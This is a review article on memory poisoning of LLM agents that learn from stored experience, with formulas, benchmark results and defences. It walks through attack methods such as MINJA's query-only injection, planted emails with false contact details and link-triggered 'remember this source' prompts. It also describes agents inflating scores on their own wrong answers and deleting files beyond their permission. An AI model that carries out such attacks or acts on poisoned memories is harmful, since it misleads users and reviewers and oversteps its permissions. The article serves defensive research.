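# Memory poisoning of AI agents that learn from stored experience: false performance records, steered retrieval and misleading explanations

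## How an agent learns from stored episodes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, so an agent that fails at a task will probably fail at similar ones later. Giving the agent an external memory is a cheaper remedy than retraining the model. After each task, the agent records what it did and how well that went. Before each new task, it looks up similar records and works from them. An *episode* is the stored record of one past task. The *memory bank* is the collection of all episodes, together with any lessons the agent has drawn from them.

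Memory poisoning is the deliberate corruption of that store. An attacker who gets a false record into it does not need to change the model, because the agent will later retrieve the record and treat it as its own experience.

### The loop, and one episode in it

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, set the loop out formally for an agent that does research on the web. They borrow from case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a past one. Given a task, the agent retrieves past cases, has the language model adapt them into a plan, carries out the plan, receives a reward (1 for success, 0 for failure) and adds the new case to its bank. The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with memory $M$ is then

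$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c).$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of retrieving case $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the probability that the language model chooses $a$ given $c$. The agent learns only through changes to $M$ and $\mu$, while the language model stays fixed, so anyone who can alter either $M$ or $\mu$ can alter what the agent does.

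An invented example may help. A company runs an agent that answers staff questions from its sales database. In early April someone in finance asks about refunds, and the agent afterwards stores this episode:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | How much did we refund to customers in March? |
| Actions | Select the orders placed in March; add up the refunds on them |
| Outcome | £48,200 |
| Stored score | 0.9 out of 1 |
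| Source | Request from a finance user, 3 April; score from the agent's own grading |
| Embedding | (3, 4) |

The answer is wrong because the user wanted the money refunded in March, but the agent added up refunds on orders *placed* in March, which leaves out a March refund on a February order. The agent still gave itself 0.9 because the query ran without an error and returned a plausible figure. This is an *inflated score*, a stored score higher than the episode's true worth.

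In May the same user asks for the April refunds. The agent retrieves the March episode, sees a method with a high score, and changes only the month. The new total is wrong in the same way, but the agent again gives itself a score of 0.9. Even without an attack, the bank now holds two high-scoring episodes with the same error, and the agent will probably retrieve both for a request in June.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, use a memory bank with the same structure, storing each episode as a query, a response and a score. They stress that the score acts as a reward signal once it affects which records the agent selects or how much it trusts them, even though the model's parameters don't change. In a benchmark, the score can come from an answer key, but a deployed agent usually has no key, so the agent itself or a related model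 grades the response. Any inflation in the grade can then compound as the agent reuses the record.

### Embeddings and top-k retrieval

A memory bank soon grows too long for the agent to read before every task, so it needs a cheap way to find the relevant entries. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model, the text encoder, produces it in such a way that texts with similar meaning get lists that lie close together. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers; the sample episode has two so that the arithmetic fits on a line. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

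$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Suppose the request about April refunds has the embedding (4, 3) and the bank holds three episodes:

| Stored request | Embedding | Cosine similarity to (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds in March | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Late deliveries in March | (0, 5) | (0 + 15) / (5 × 5) = 0.60 |
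| Reset a colleague's password | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0 |

*Top-k retrieval* fetches the k records most similar to the current request. With k = 1, the agent gets the record of the March refunds. With k = 2, it also gets the record of the late deliveries, even though that record is of little use. The rule returns k records however poor the match, unless the designer sets a minimum similarity.

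That calculation used neither the score nor the actions. The basic version of Memento also encodes only the text of the task and stores the plan and the reward unencoded. A record's position in the bank therefore depends only on how its request is worded.

Zhou and colleagues built another retriever, in which a small neural network learns from past rewards to estimate how likely a case is to help with a given task. The agent then retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. False rewards can therefore change which cases the agent retrieves, whereas under plain similarity a false score only changes how much the agent trusts a record it would have retrieved anyway. Anyone protecting a memory therefore needs to know which kind of retriever it has.

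### Raw episodes and distilled lessons

Memento stores each case in fairly raw form, as the task, the plan and whether the plan worked, and it keeps failures as well as successes. Zhou and colleagues report that this memory raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks outside the distribution the agent had learned on.

Other systems store conclusions from past runs. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each finished run succeeded, then distils it into at most three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short body of advice. The model is told to explain why a successful approach worked, or what went wrong in a failed one and how to prevent it. On 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of web navigation, these lessons raised the success rate of an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the shopping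 tasks, the success rate was 39.0% with no memory and 49.7% when the agent retrieved the lessons from one past run, but only 44.4% when it retrieved those from four.

Lessons are harder to check than episodes. A ReasoningBank entry still holds the original request and the full run, but the agent sees only the titles and bodies of the lessons, which the software pastes into its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request). If the judge marks a failed run as a success, the model then writes an explanation of why the failed method works.

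Ouyang and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with the true outcomes on the shopping tasks and found that 72.7% were correct. They then simulated judges of varying accuracy by flipping verdicts at random, and the agent's success rate differed little when the judge's accuracy was between 70% and 90%. This suggests that the agent can tolerate random errors in that range, but it is weaker evidence that the agent could tolerate an attack, because an attacker would choose which verdicts to flip.

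*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an unverified statement can become a harmful lesson. A statement in an agent's memory equates routine cleanup with clearing the entire workspace. It remains after the session ends, and the extraction step turns it into a lesson. When a user later asks the agent to remove only the temporary files and keep the project files, the agent follows the lesson and deletes files it had no permission to touch. The format of title, description and body has no field for where a lesson came from. Chen and colleagues therefore add a record of origin, generally called *provenance*, that links each lesson to its source run, the supporting events and a version number.

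### Agents copy what they retrieve

All of this would matter less if agents treated retrieved records as loose suggestions. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely they follow them. They ran three agents, mostly on the model GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It had 2,392 tasks and retrieved four records for each.
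- AgentDriver predicts the path of a self-driving car. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one record for each.
- CIC-IoT Agent reads features of network traffic and names the type of attack. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three records for each.

For every task, the researchers compared the new request with the retrieved requests, and the new output with the retrieved outputs. For EHRAgent, they measured the similarity between outputs with a tool for detecting plagiarised code. The more a past request resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the past output. They call this tendency *experience-following*, and they saw it again when they ran the driving agent on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. These models all date from 2024, so the study doesn't show how strongly newer ones copy.

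Copying makes the memory useful, provided that the records are good. Xiong and colleagues tested what happens when they are not by starting each agent from the same small bank and varying the rule for adding records. The figures are accuracy for EHRAgent and CIC-IoT Agent, and for AgentDriver the share of predicted paths that stayed close enough to the true one.

| Rule for storing new episodes | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
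|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Store everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Store what a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

All three agents performed worst when they stored everything. For CIC-IoT Agent, the gap between storing everything and storing nothing was a quarter of a percentage point, or about three tasks in 1,200, which is too small to rely on; the other two gaps are substantial. The gains from selecting what to store depend on the filter. With a language model as the filter, EHRAgent nearly doubled its starting accuracy, but AgentDriver did worse than if it had stored nothing. The bottom row, which Xiong and colleagues describe as strict human evaluation, is close to a best case because they simulated the human by comparing each output with the known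 correct answer, which a deployed agent does not have.

Performance suffers under "store everything" because the agent copies errors from stored outputs into new ones. In a further test on AgentDriver, the researchers let the agent retrieve the same past tasks but replaced its own stored outputs with the correct paths, and the agent immediately did better. Under the two looser rules, its shortfall against this error-free version kept growing, because each flawed output entered the bank and became a model for later ones. Under the strict rule, the shortfall shrank and had vanished after about 2,000 tasks. Xiong and colleagues also corrupted the starting records with random noise and added nothing afterwards, which is about as close as the study comes to testing a poisoned bank. Performance dropped within 500 tasks.

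Deleting bad records helps only if the scorer can identify them. One rule deleted any record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor average results. When results were scored against correct answers, the rule raised CIC-IoT Agent's performance from 63.33% to 67.67%. It lowered performance from 60.67% to 53.08% when the language model scored the results instead, presumably because it deleted useful records.

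### What an attacker can change

The refund episode went wrong by accident, but an attacker could cause the same result by falsifying the score, steering retrieval or making the explanation misleading.

A *poisoned record* is any record whose content, score or position an attacker has caused. A single one can inflate a method's score, steer retrieval and mislead a human reviewer. A raised score makes a bad method look proven, and the agent then copies it with more confidence. To steer retrieval, the attacker words the record so that its embedding lands near the requests they care about, and the agent fetches it ahead of honest records. The explanation matters because a human reviewer may be the last check before the agent acts. Some agents justify a choice with an *explanation template*, a fixed form that they fill from retrieved episodes, such as "The agent chose this method because it scored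 0.9 on a similar task in April." If the April record is false, the reviewer reads a false reason, even though the sentence accurately reports what the agent retrieved.

Memory poisoning resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. They differ mainly in how long they last. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that injected text must be in the model's context each time it is to work, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write. A plain injection stops working when the session ends, but a poisoned record stays in memory and may be retrieved by a later request, perhaps weeks afterwards. The logs of that later session may contain nothing hostile except what the agent retrieved from its own memory. The record doesn't have to contain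 a command either, since it can be a fabricated account of a successful task, which looks much like a genuine one.

### Three success rates

Because a poisoning attack has to get through several stages, one percentage rarely describes it. Three rates cover the stages:

- The *injection success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker's content ends up in the memory bank.
- The *retrieval success rate* is the share of later tasks in which the agent fetches poisoned content.
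- The *attack success rate* is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and 60 of them leave a record in the bank. The agent then handles 200 more tasks, retrieves a poisoned record in 50 of them, and takes the attacker's action in 20. The rates are 60% for storage, 25% for retrieval and 10% for action. The last two will usually be far higher if a study counts only the requests the attacker targeted than if it counts everything the agent does.

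Published figures do not always follow these definitions, and those from MPBench, the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built, are the most likely to mislead. Its "attack success rate" is the share of test cases in which the malicious instruction reaches persistent memory, which is an injection success rate. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of those successful writes in which the agent's later response reflects the planted instruction, which requires more than retrieving it. If 60 instructions reach memory in 100 test cases and 24 of those 60 shape a later response, MPBench would report an attack success rate of 60% and a retrieval success rate of 40%. The reader has to multiply the two to find that the whole attack worked in 24% of cases.

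## Finding out who can write to the memory

Protecting a memory bank starts with listing its *write channels*, the routes by which text can become a stored record, and the access an attacker needs for each. A database administrator can edit the refund agent's bank directly, and anyone on the staff can add a record by asking a question. A customer may also be able to add one by typing into the comment field of an order, if the agent reads that field during a task and stores a summary of it.

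Direct access to the memory gives an attacker the most power, but few attackers have it. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, point out that earlier attacks on agent memory often assumed such access, although most attackers can only send requests and read the replies. Passwords, permissions and access logs are the usual protection against direct editing, but they do much less against people who get the agent to write to the memory for them.

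### What an outsider needs for each channel

Dash and colleagues designed MPBench around an attacker with very little access. This attacker cannot read or edit the memory, cannot send messages as the user and does not know which model the agent runs on. They can only plant text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The benchmark covers four write channels:

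| Write channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command itself | To know that the agent responds to plain-language instructions |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any incoming text that seems worth keeping | The model's reading of the policy | Text that looks worth keeping |
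| Compaction, in which the agent condenses a long history into notes | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | Enough text to bring on a summary, and a claim that survives it |
| Experience turned into a procedure | A finished task, a recovered error or a correction by the user | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | To know that the agent saves procedures |

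Dash and colleagues trace the exposure of these channels to nine weaknesses:

- **In the model.** It takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence on a web page for a command. It also cannot reliably tell which source a statement in its context came from.
- **In the prompts.** The storage policy often asks only for "relevant" or "important" information. The prompt for compaction usually does not ask the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.
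- **In the surrounding software.** Nothing checks a record between the decision to write and the write itself. Text from all sources shares one context. An outsider can bring on compaction by supplying long text. Nothing inspects a new procedure before the agent saves it. Finally, an agent that refines its own procedures treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so a harmful step becomes harder to dislodge with use.

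The researchers ran six classes of attack on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "stored and followed" is the product of MPBench's two published rates.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that tells the agent to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
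| The same, but set off by a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A claim repeated until compaction preserves it | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| A false fact that looks like useful background | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| A task whose steps, one of them harmful, become a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

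On average, HERMES stored the planted instruction in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. The gap is wider for the whole attack, which succeeded in roughly 43% of cases on HERMES and 5% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute this to how freely HERMES uses its memory. Its storage policy is more permissive, and it compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. They conclude that agents that write to memory and retrieve from it more aggressively are easier to poison.

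The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two agents and one model, and the agents differ in more than their memory settings. A stronger test would vary the storage policy and the loading rule within a single agent. For an agent that learns from episodes, invented successes are the most relevant class because they imitate the format of an episode. OpenClaw stored almost a third of these and HERMES almost three quarters.

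### An ordinary user who only asks questions

MPBench excludes both attackers who are users and memory that several users share. Dong and colleagues studied that combination. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker has an ordinary account on an agent whose memory bank serves all users, and cannot alter the bank or anyone else's requests.

The agent writes the poisoned records itself. Suppose an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. They ask a normal question about A and add a false reason for looking under B. The agent accepts the reason, works out an answer from B's data, and stores the request and its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the request with less and less of the false reason. The agent still goes to B because it now retrieves its own earlier records and copies them. Eventually the memory bank holds an ordinary question about A, with the false link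 only in the stored reasoning. Another user's question about A will closely resemble the poisoned one, so the agent is likely to retrieve that record.

Dong and colleagues tested three agents on four datasets. EHRAgent, the health-records agent described earlier, used two collections of hospital data, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP, a shopping agent, used Webshop, a simulated online store. A question-answering agent took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Each setting had nine pairs of a victim term and a target, such as two patients, two medicines or two products. The attack success rate is the share of test requests naming the victim in which the agent reproduced the attacker's reasoning.

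| Agent and dataset | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the MINJA paper as claiming over 95% injection success everywhere and over 70% attack success on most datasets. These results support the claim about injection. Attack success averages 76.8% but exceeds 70% in only half of the settings.

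Average performance on requests that did not mention the victim fell by less than two percentage points on the three hospital and shopping datasets, so the owner would probably not notice the attack from overall accuracy. It fell by ten points on MMLU.

User feedback is a weak barrier in the design that Dong and colleagues assume, because the agent uses the user's feedback to decide whether to store a run, and during the attack that user is the attacker. Screening requests with a language model gave uneven results. GPT-4o, told to flag requests that redirect one patient's data to another, caught 131 of 135 attack requests on MIMIC-III and none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general instruction to flag anything risky worked well on eICU, where the model caught 121 of 135 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest requests. With the same instruction, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks,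 and on MIMIC-III it wrongly flagged 34 of 50 honest requests.

Giving each user a separate memory prevents an attacker from poisoning other users' memories just by asking the agent questions. The attacker could still hijack a victim's account, as Dong and colleagues point out, but that is much harder. The main drawback of separate memories is that users no longer benefit from each other's experience, which is often the reason for sharing a memory.

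### How honest records weaken the attack

The memory banks in those tests were small. EHRAgent started with four records and the other agents with none. For each victim, the researchers then mixed 15 attack requests (10 on MMLU) with 50 honest ones (30 on MMLU), none of which mentioned the victim. A bank in real use would hold many more honest records, which would compete with the poisoned ones for the top-k places.

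Dong and colleagues checked this by varying the number of honest requests from 25 to 100. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On eICU it stayed above 80%, and on Webshop above 95%. They suggest it fell on MIMIC-III because the questions there are short and follow the same pattern for every patient, so an honest question about another patient can easily displace a poisoned record.

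Sunil and colleagues re-tested the attack in January 2026 on a health-records agent that retrieved three records per request. They used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false reason, first with an empty memory bank and then with six genuine records already in it, two of them about the victim patient. In later runs, they also raised the number of records retrieved.

| Honest records at the start | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
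|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The last two rows used four attack requests instead of two, but that change made no significant difference on its own. Retrieving more records made a difference because the poisoned ones were then among those retrieved again. With Llama, nearly every injection still succeeded while the attack success rate was zero, so the poisoned records were still in memory, but the legitimate records kept them from taking effect.

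Six honest records gave more protection here than a hundred did on eICU, most likely because two of the six were about the victim, whereas none of Dong and colleagues' honest requests were. If so, protection depends much more on how many honest records are close to the targeted request than on the total size of the memory bank. An attacker could respond by choosing a subject the memory barely covers, such as a new patient or a rarely used supplier.

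Sunil and colleagues go further and argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison in this way. Their data are too limited to support that claim. They tested one pair of patients with at most four attack requests, compared with 15 for each victim in the original study. Their agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so the results may differ for a retriever that uses embeddings.

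They also tried a defence that gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combines a language model's assessment with checks for dangerous code, known signs of poisoning and agreement with the dataset's correct answers. Only records that score above a threshold enter the memory bank, and their scores fall as they age. The researchers tested the defence on 101 poisoned requests, using the same model as agent and guard in each run.

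With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates that reached the scoring stage, including the honest ones, so it kept poisoned records out only by leaving the memory bank empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were poisoned. Every stored record had a trust score of 1.0, so no later threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the honest ones. A model assigns the trust score, which can be inflated like any other stored score.

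### Poisoning through email and calendar invitations

An attacker without an account can still write to some assistants' memory by sending an email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, preprint, July 2026) studies assistants that watch a user's inbox and calendar and remember what arrives. In its leading example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant stores the claim. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

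They adapted five published memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to this job and ran each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of 16 scenarios placed one malicious message in a memory built from a simulated five-day working week. On average, the agents stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The two systems that did not always store it, Mem0 and ExpeL, both transform incoming text before saving it.

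ExpeL was also the least likely to act on what it had stored, with rates between 28% and 63% depending on the model. It stores records of past runs, and Torres and colleagues think the agent treats these as examples, with less authority than stored facts. This is mildly encouraging for agents that learn from episodes, but the attacks here were mostly false facts and requests, which do not look much like past runs. ExpeL also obeyed 92% of ordinary prompt injections in a separate test.

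Filters built for prompt injection give uneven protection on these channels, since a false change of address, for example, contains no suspicious command for them to find. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injected instructions, caught 85% of the malicious emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Dash and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested it on MPBench, where it detected 84% of attacks with explicit commands or conspicuous repetition and 43% of those that resembled legitimate content. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help.

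Torres and colleagues therefore propose a defence, AM-Sentry, which judges whether a memory is safe to keep. It has three storage policies of increasing strictness, and an optional screen that examines memories again after retrieval. The loosest policy asks a language model only whether the information might be useful. The middle one asks it for four ratings between 0 and 1: future usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, the type of content $t$ and the trustworthiness of the origin $o$. Ordinary code then computes

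$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t\,(1 - o),$$

and admits the memory only if the usefulness score $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6.

An instruction ($t = 1$) in an untrusted email from a stranger ($o = 0.2$) gets $V = 0.8$, and the policy rejects it. A false change of address from the same stranger gets only $V = 0.08$, because contact details have $t = 0.1$. If the model rates the address as essential for future tasks ($u = 1$), $U$ is at least 0.6 even with reliability at zero, and the policy admits it. An instruction sent from a colleague's account ($o = 0.8$) gets $V = 0.2$, which also passes. The formula can therefore let through the researchers' own leading example.

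The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any memory that the model rates as too likely to cause harm, however well it does on the other items. A second model then looks for signs that the message has manipulated the first. With this policy alone, agents running on three of the four models stored an average of 15% of the attacker's messages. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, had trouble with the checklist and stored 77%. Adding the retrieval screen reduced the success rate of the whole attack to below 12% on the three stronger models and to about 20% on Llama.

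The defence reduced usefulness only slightly where Torres and colleagues describe the effect in detail. For A-Mem, the similarity of answers to a reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 under the stricter settings, though with Llama the defence also blocked many legitimate memories. These figures come from a simulated week, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They did not test the defence against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The change-of-address example suggests that such an attacker could find weaknesses to exploit.

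### What has turned up in deployed assistants

Most of the evidence so far comes from laboratories, but companies are already attempting memory poisoning in practice. Over 60 days of monitoring AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts were usually attached to a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, including some in health and finance. Free tools let anyone with a website add such a button.

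Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a memory, and it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The report also describes hiding instructions in documents and tricking users into pasting prompts, but the campaign Microsoft observed relied on links.

The links matter when listing channels because an outsider can use them to send a message as the user. MPBench assumes that outsiders cannot do this, but one click on a link is enough. A memory system that records only "user" as the source would label the planted message as fully trusted. Under AM-Sentry's middle policy, a statement from the user has $o = 1$, so $V$ is zero whatever the message contains. To prevent this, the software would have to record that the prompt came from a link. Microsoft advises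 security teams to search their logs for links that open an assistant with a prompt about remembering or trusting a source, and tells users to inspect their saved memories.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives memory poisoning its own entry, ASI06, in its list of top risks for AI agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises the entry as covering false knowledge in document stores, memory and context windows that affects later sessions or other agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of the entry, describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. It could turn a routine developer workflow into a persistent prompt injection. The finding shows that a widely used product was exposed, but not how often attackers exploited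 it.

### Signed provenance and its limit

If the agent could recognise its own records, it could ignore any that someone else had planted in the bank. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) proposes digital signatures for this. A digital signature is a short code computed from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner of the secret key produced the code and that the text has not changed since.

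In their scheme, the agent keeps its secret key $K_{\mathrm{priv}}$ in a protected part of the machine. After it completes a task and the environment confirms the result, it computes

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(q \,\Vert\, R_q),\; K_{\mathrm{priv}}\big)$$

and stores the signature $\sigma$ with the episode. Here $q$ is the request, $R_q$ is the record of what the agent did, $\Vert$ joins the two texts, and $H$ is a hash function, which condenses them into a fixed-length fingerprint. Whenever the agent retrieves records, the software checks each signature and discards any record without a valid one.

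Srivastava and He propose signing memory records as a possible defence but do not test it. Signing would address the attack in their paper, in which a document contains code that writes invented successes into the memory when the agent runs it, because those records never pass through the signing step. It would also catch records that an intruder inserts into the database without the key.

A valid signature shows who wrote a record, but a record the agent wrote can still be false. In MINJA, the agent produces the poisoned reasoning and stores it as its own work. An assistant that summarises a malicious email also writes the summary itself. If the agent signs whatever it stores, all of these records will carry valid signatures, and so will the refund episode with its inflated score. The scheme depends on the environment having validated the task, and many agents have no such validation. EHRAgent,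 for example, stored every run in the MINJA tests.

The formula has a narrower gap as well, because it covers the request and the actions but not the score, the source or the date. An intruder with access to the database could raise a stored score from 0.2 to 0.9 without invalidating the signature. Signing the complete record would close that gap but would not reveal deletions, so an intruder could still promote a poisoned record by deleting the legitimate ones that compete with it.

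Signatures are more useful when the signed record includes where its content came from. The owner can then set rules by source, such as never letting text from an outside email change a payment address. The software has to attach the source, because the model cannot reliably identify it. When the agent condenses material from several sources into one memory, the software should list every source and apply the rule for the least trusted one.

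## What a false performance score does

A false score can make an agent retrieve an episode more often if the agent ranks episodes by score, and rely on that episode more if the agent reads the score. The two effects multiply in an agent that does both.

Asadolahi and colleagues put this into a formula. They define the influence of episode $i$ on the agent as

$$\text{influence}_i = \mu_i \, \tau(Q_i),$$

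where $Q_i$ is the stored score, $\mu_i$ is the probability that the agent retrieves the episode, and $\tau(Q_i)$ is a trust weight, a number for how heavily the agent leans on a record with that score. The trust weight never falls as the score rises. Adding up the influence of all the bad episodes measures how far bad experience shapes what the agent does.

Their first theorem compares that sum in two banks that hold the same episodes. In the honest bank, every bad episode has a score of 0 and every good one a score of 1. In the inflated bank, the bad episodes have a score of $b$, which is above 0 and at most 1, and the good ones still have 1. The amplification $A$ is the sum for the inflated bank divided by the sum for the honest one, and it splits into two factors:

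$$A = A_{\mathrm{ret}} \times A_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

The retrieval factor $A_{\mathrm{ret}}$ is how many times more often the agent retrieves bad episodes. The trust factor $A_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is how many times more heavily it relies on each one it retrieves.

### Ranking by score

The theorem calculates the retrieval factor using the softmax rule, which turns scores into probabilities. Under this rule, the chance of retrieving an episode with score $Q_i$ is proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$. The number $T$, called the temperature, sets how much the score matters. At a high temperature, scores barely affect retrieval, and as $T$ approaches 0, the rule becomes top-k ranking by score.

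Suppose the bank holds $W$ bad episodes and $R$ good ones. With honest scores, each bad episode has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and each good one a weight of $e^{1/T}$, so the bad ones' share of retrieval is $W / (W + Re^{1/T})$. Raising their scores to $b$ multiplies each bad episode's weight by $e^{b/T}$. Dividing the new share by the old one gives

$$A_{\mathrm{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R e^{1/T}} \le e^{b/T}.$$

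The share grows by a factor of a little less than $e^{b/T}$ because the total weight in the bank grows too. When bad episodes are rare, the total barely changes and the factor is close to $e^{b/T}$.

For example, with 10 bad episodes, 100 good ones and $T = 0.5$, each good episode has a weight of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Score on the bad episodes | Weight of each | Their share of retrieval | Amplification | $e^{b/T}$ |
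|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 1 | 1.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 9.1% | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 2 (outside the theorem's range) | 54.6 | 42.5% | 31.8 | 54.6 |

With their scores raised to 1, the bad episodes are indistinguishable from the good ones, and the agent retrieves them in proportion to their numbers, 10 in 110. Their share can't exceed that at any temperature as long as the good episodes have the highest possible score, 1. The theorem doesn't go beyond this point because it limits $b$ to at most 1.

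The last row extends the same calculation to a system that accepts a score of 2. Ten episodes with that score account for more than two fifths of all retrieval, and lowering the temperature to $T = 0.1$ would raise their share to 99.95%. Under strict ranking by score, even a score of 1.01 would put a bad episode ahead of every good one.

Scores therefore need a cap, and the software should apply it when reading scores as well as when writing them, because an intruder who edits the database directly bypasses the write check. Even so, a forged score of 1 can stay within the cap and outrank good work that a careful grader gave 0.7. In the example, this raises the bad episodes' share from 9.1% to 15.4%.

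The size of the whole bank can also be misleading if an agent first picks out the records that resemble the request and ranks only those by score. $W$ and $R$ are then the numbers of bad and good episodes among these candidates. Suppose the sales agent finds one forged episode about refunds and three honest ones. At $T = 0.5$, the forged episode's share is 4.3% with a score of 0, 25% with a score of 1 and 71% with a score of 2. This agrees with the re-tests of MINJA, which found that a few honest records on the targeted subject can protect an agent better than many records on other subjects.

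### Trusting a record once it is retrieved

If the agent retrieves by similarity alone, scores don't affect what it fetches and $A_{\mathrm{ret}} = 1$. The trust factor remains:

$$A_{\mathrm{tr}} = \frac{\tau(b)}{\tau(0)}.$$

Suppose an agent copies the method from one in ten episodes marked as failures and from six in ten marked as successes (these numbers are invented). Marking a bad episode as a success then makes it six times as influential. If the agent also ranks episodes by score, as in the example above, the two effects combined make it about 41 times as influential.

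Real values of $\tau$ are hard to find. Asadolahi and colleagues looked for the trust effect in an agent that writes database queries. They tested it on the 1,534 development questions of BIRD, a benchmark that runs each query and compares its result with that of a reference query. The agent never saw the reference queries. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past episodes and saw the pass or fail grade it had given each one.

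The agent's error rate was 32% when none of the retrieved episodes were wrong ones marked as correct, and 61% when all of them were. Because scores played no part in retrieval, the researchers attributed the difference to the trust factor. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because an agent that ignored the scores and copied whatever SQL it retrieved would also make more mistakes after reading wrong examples.

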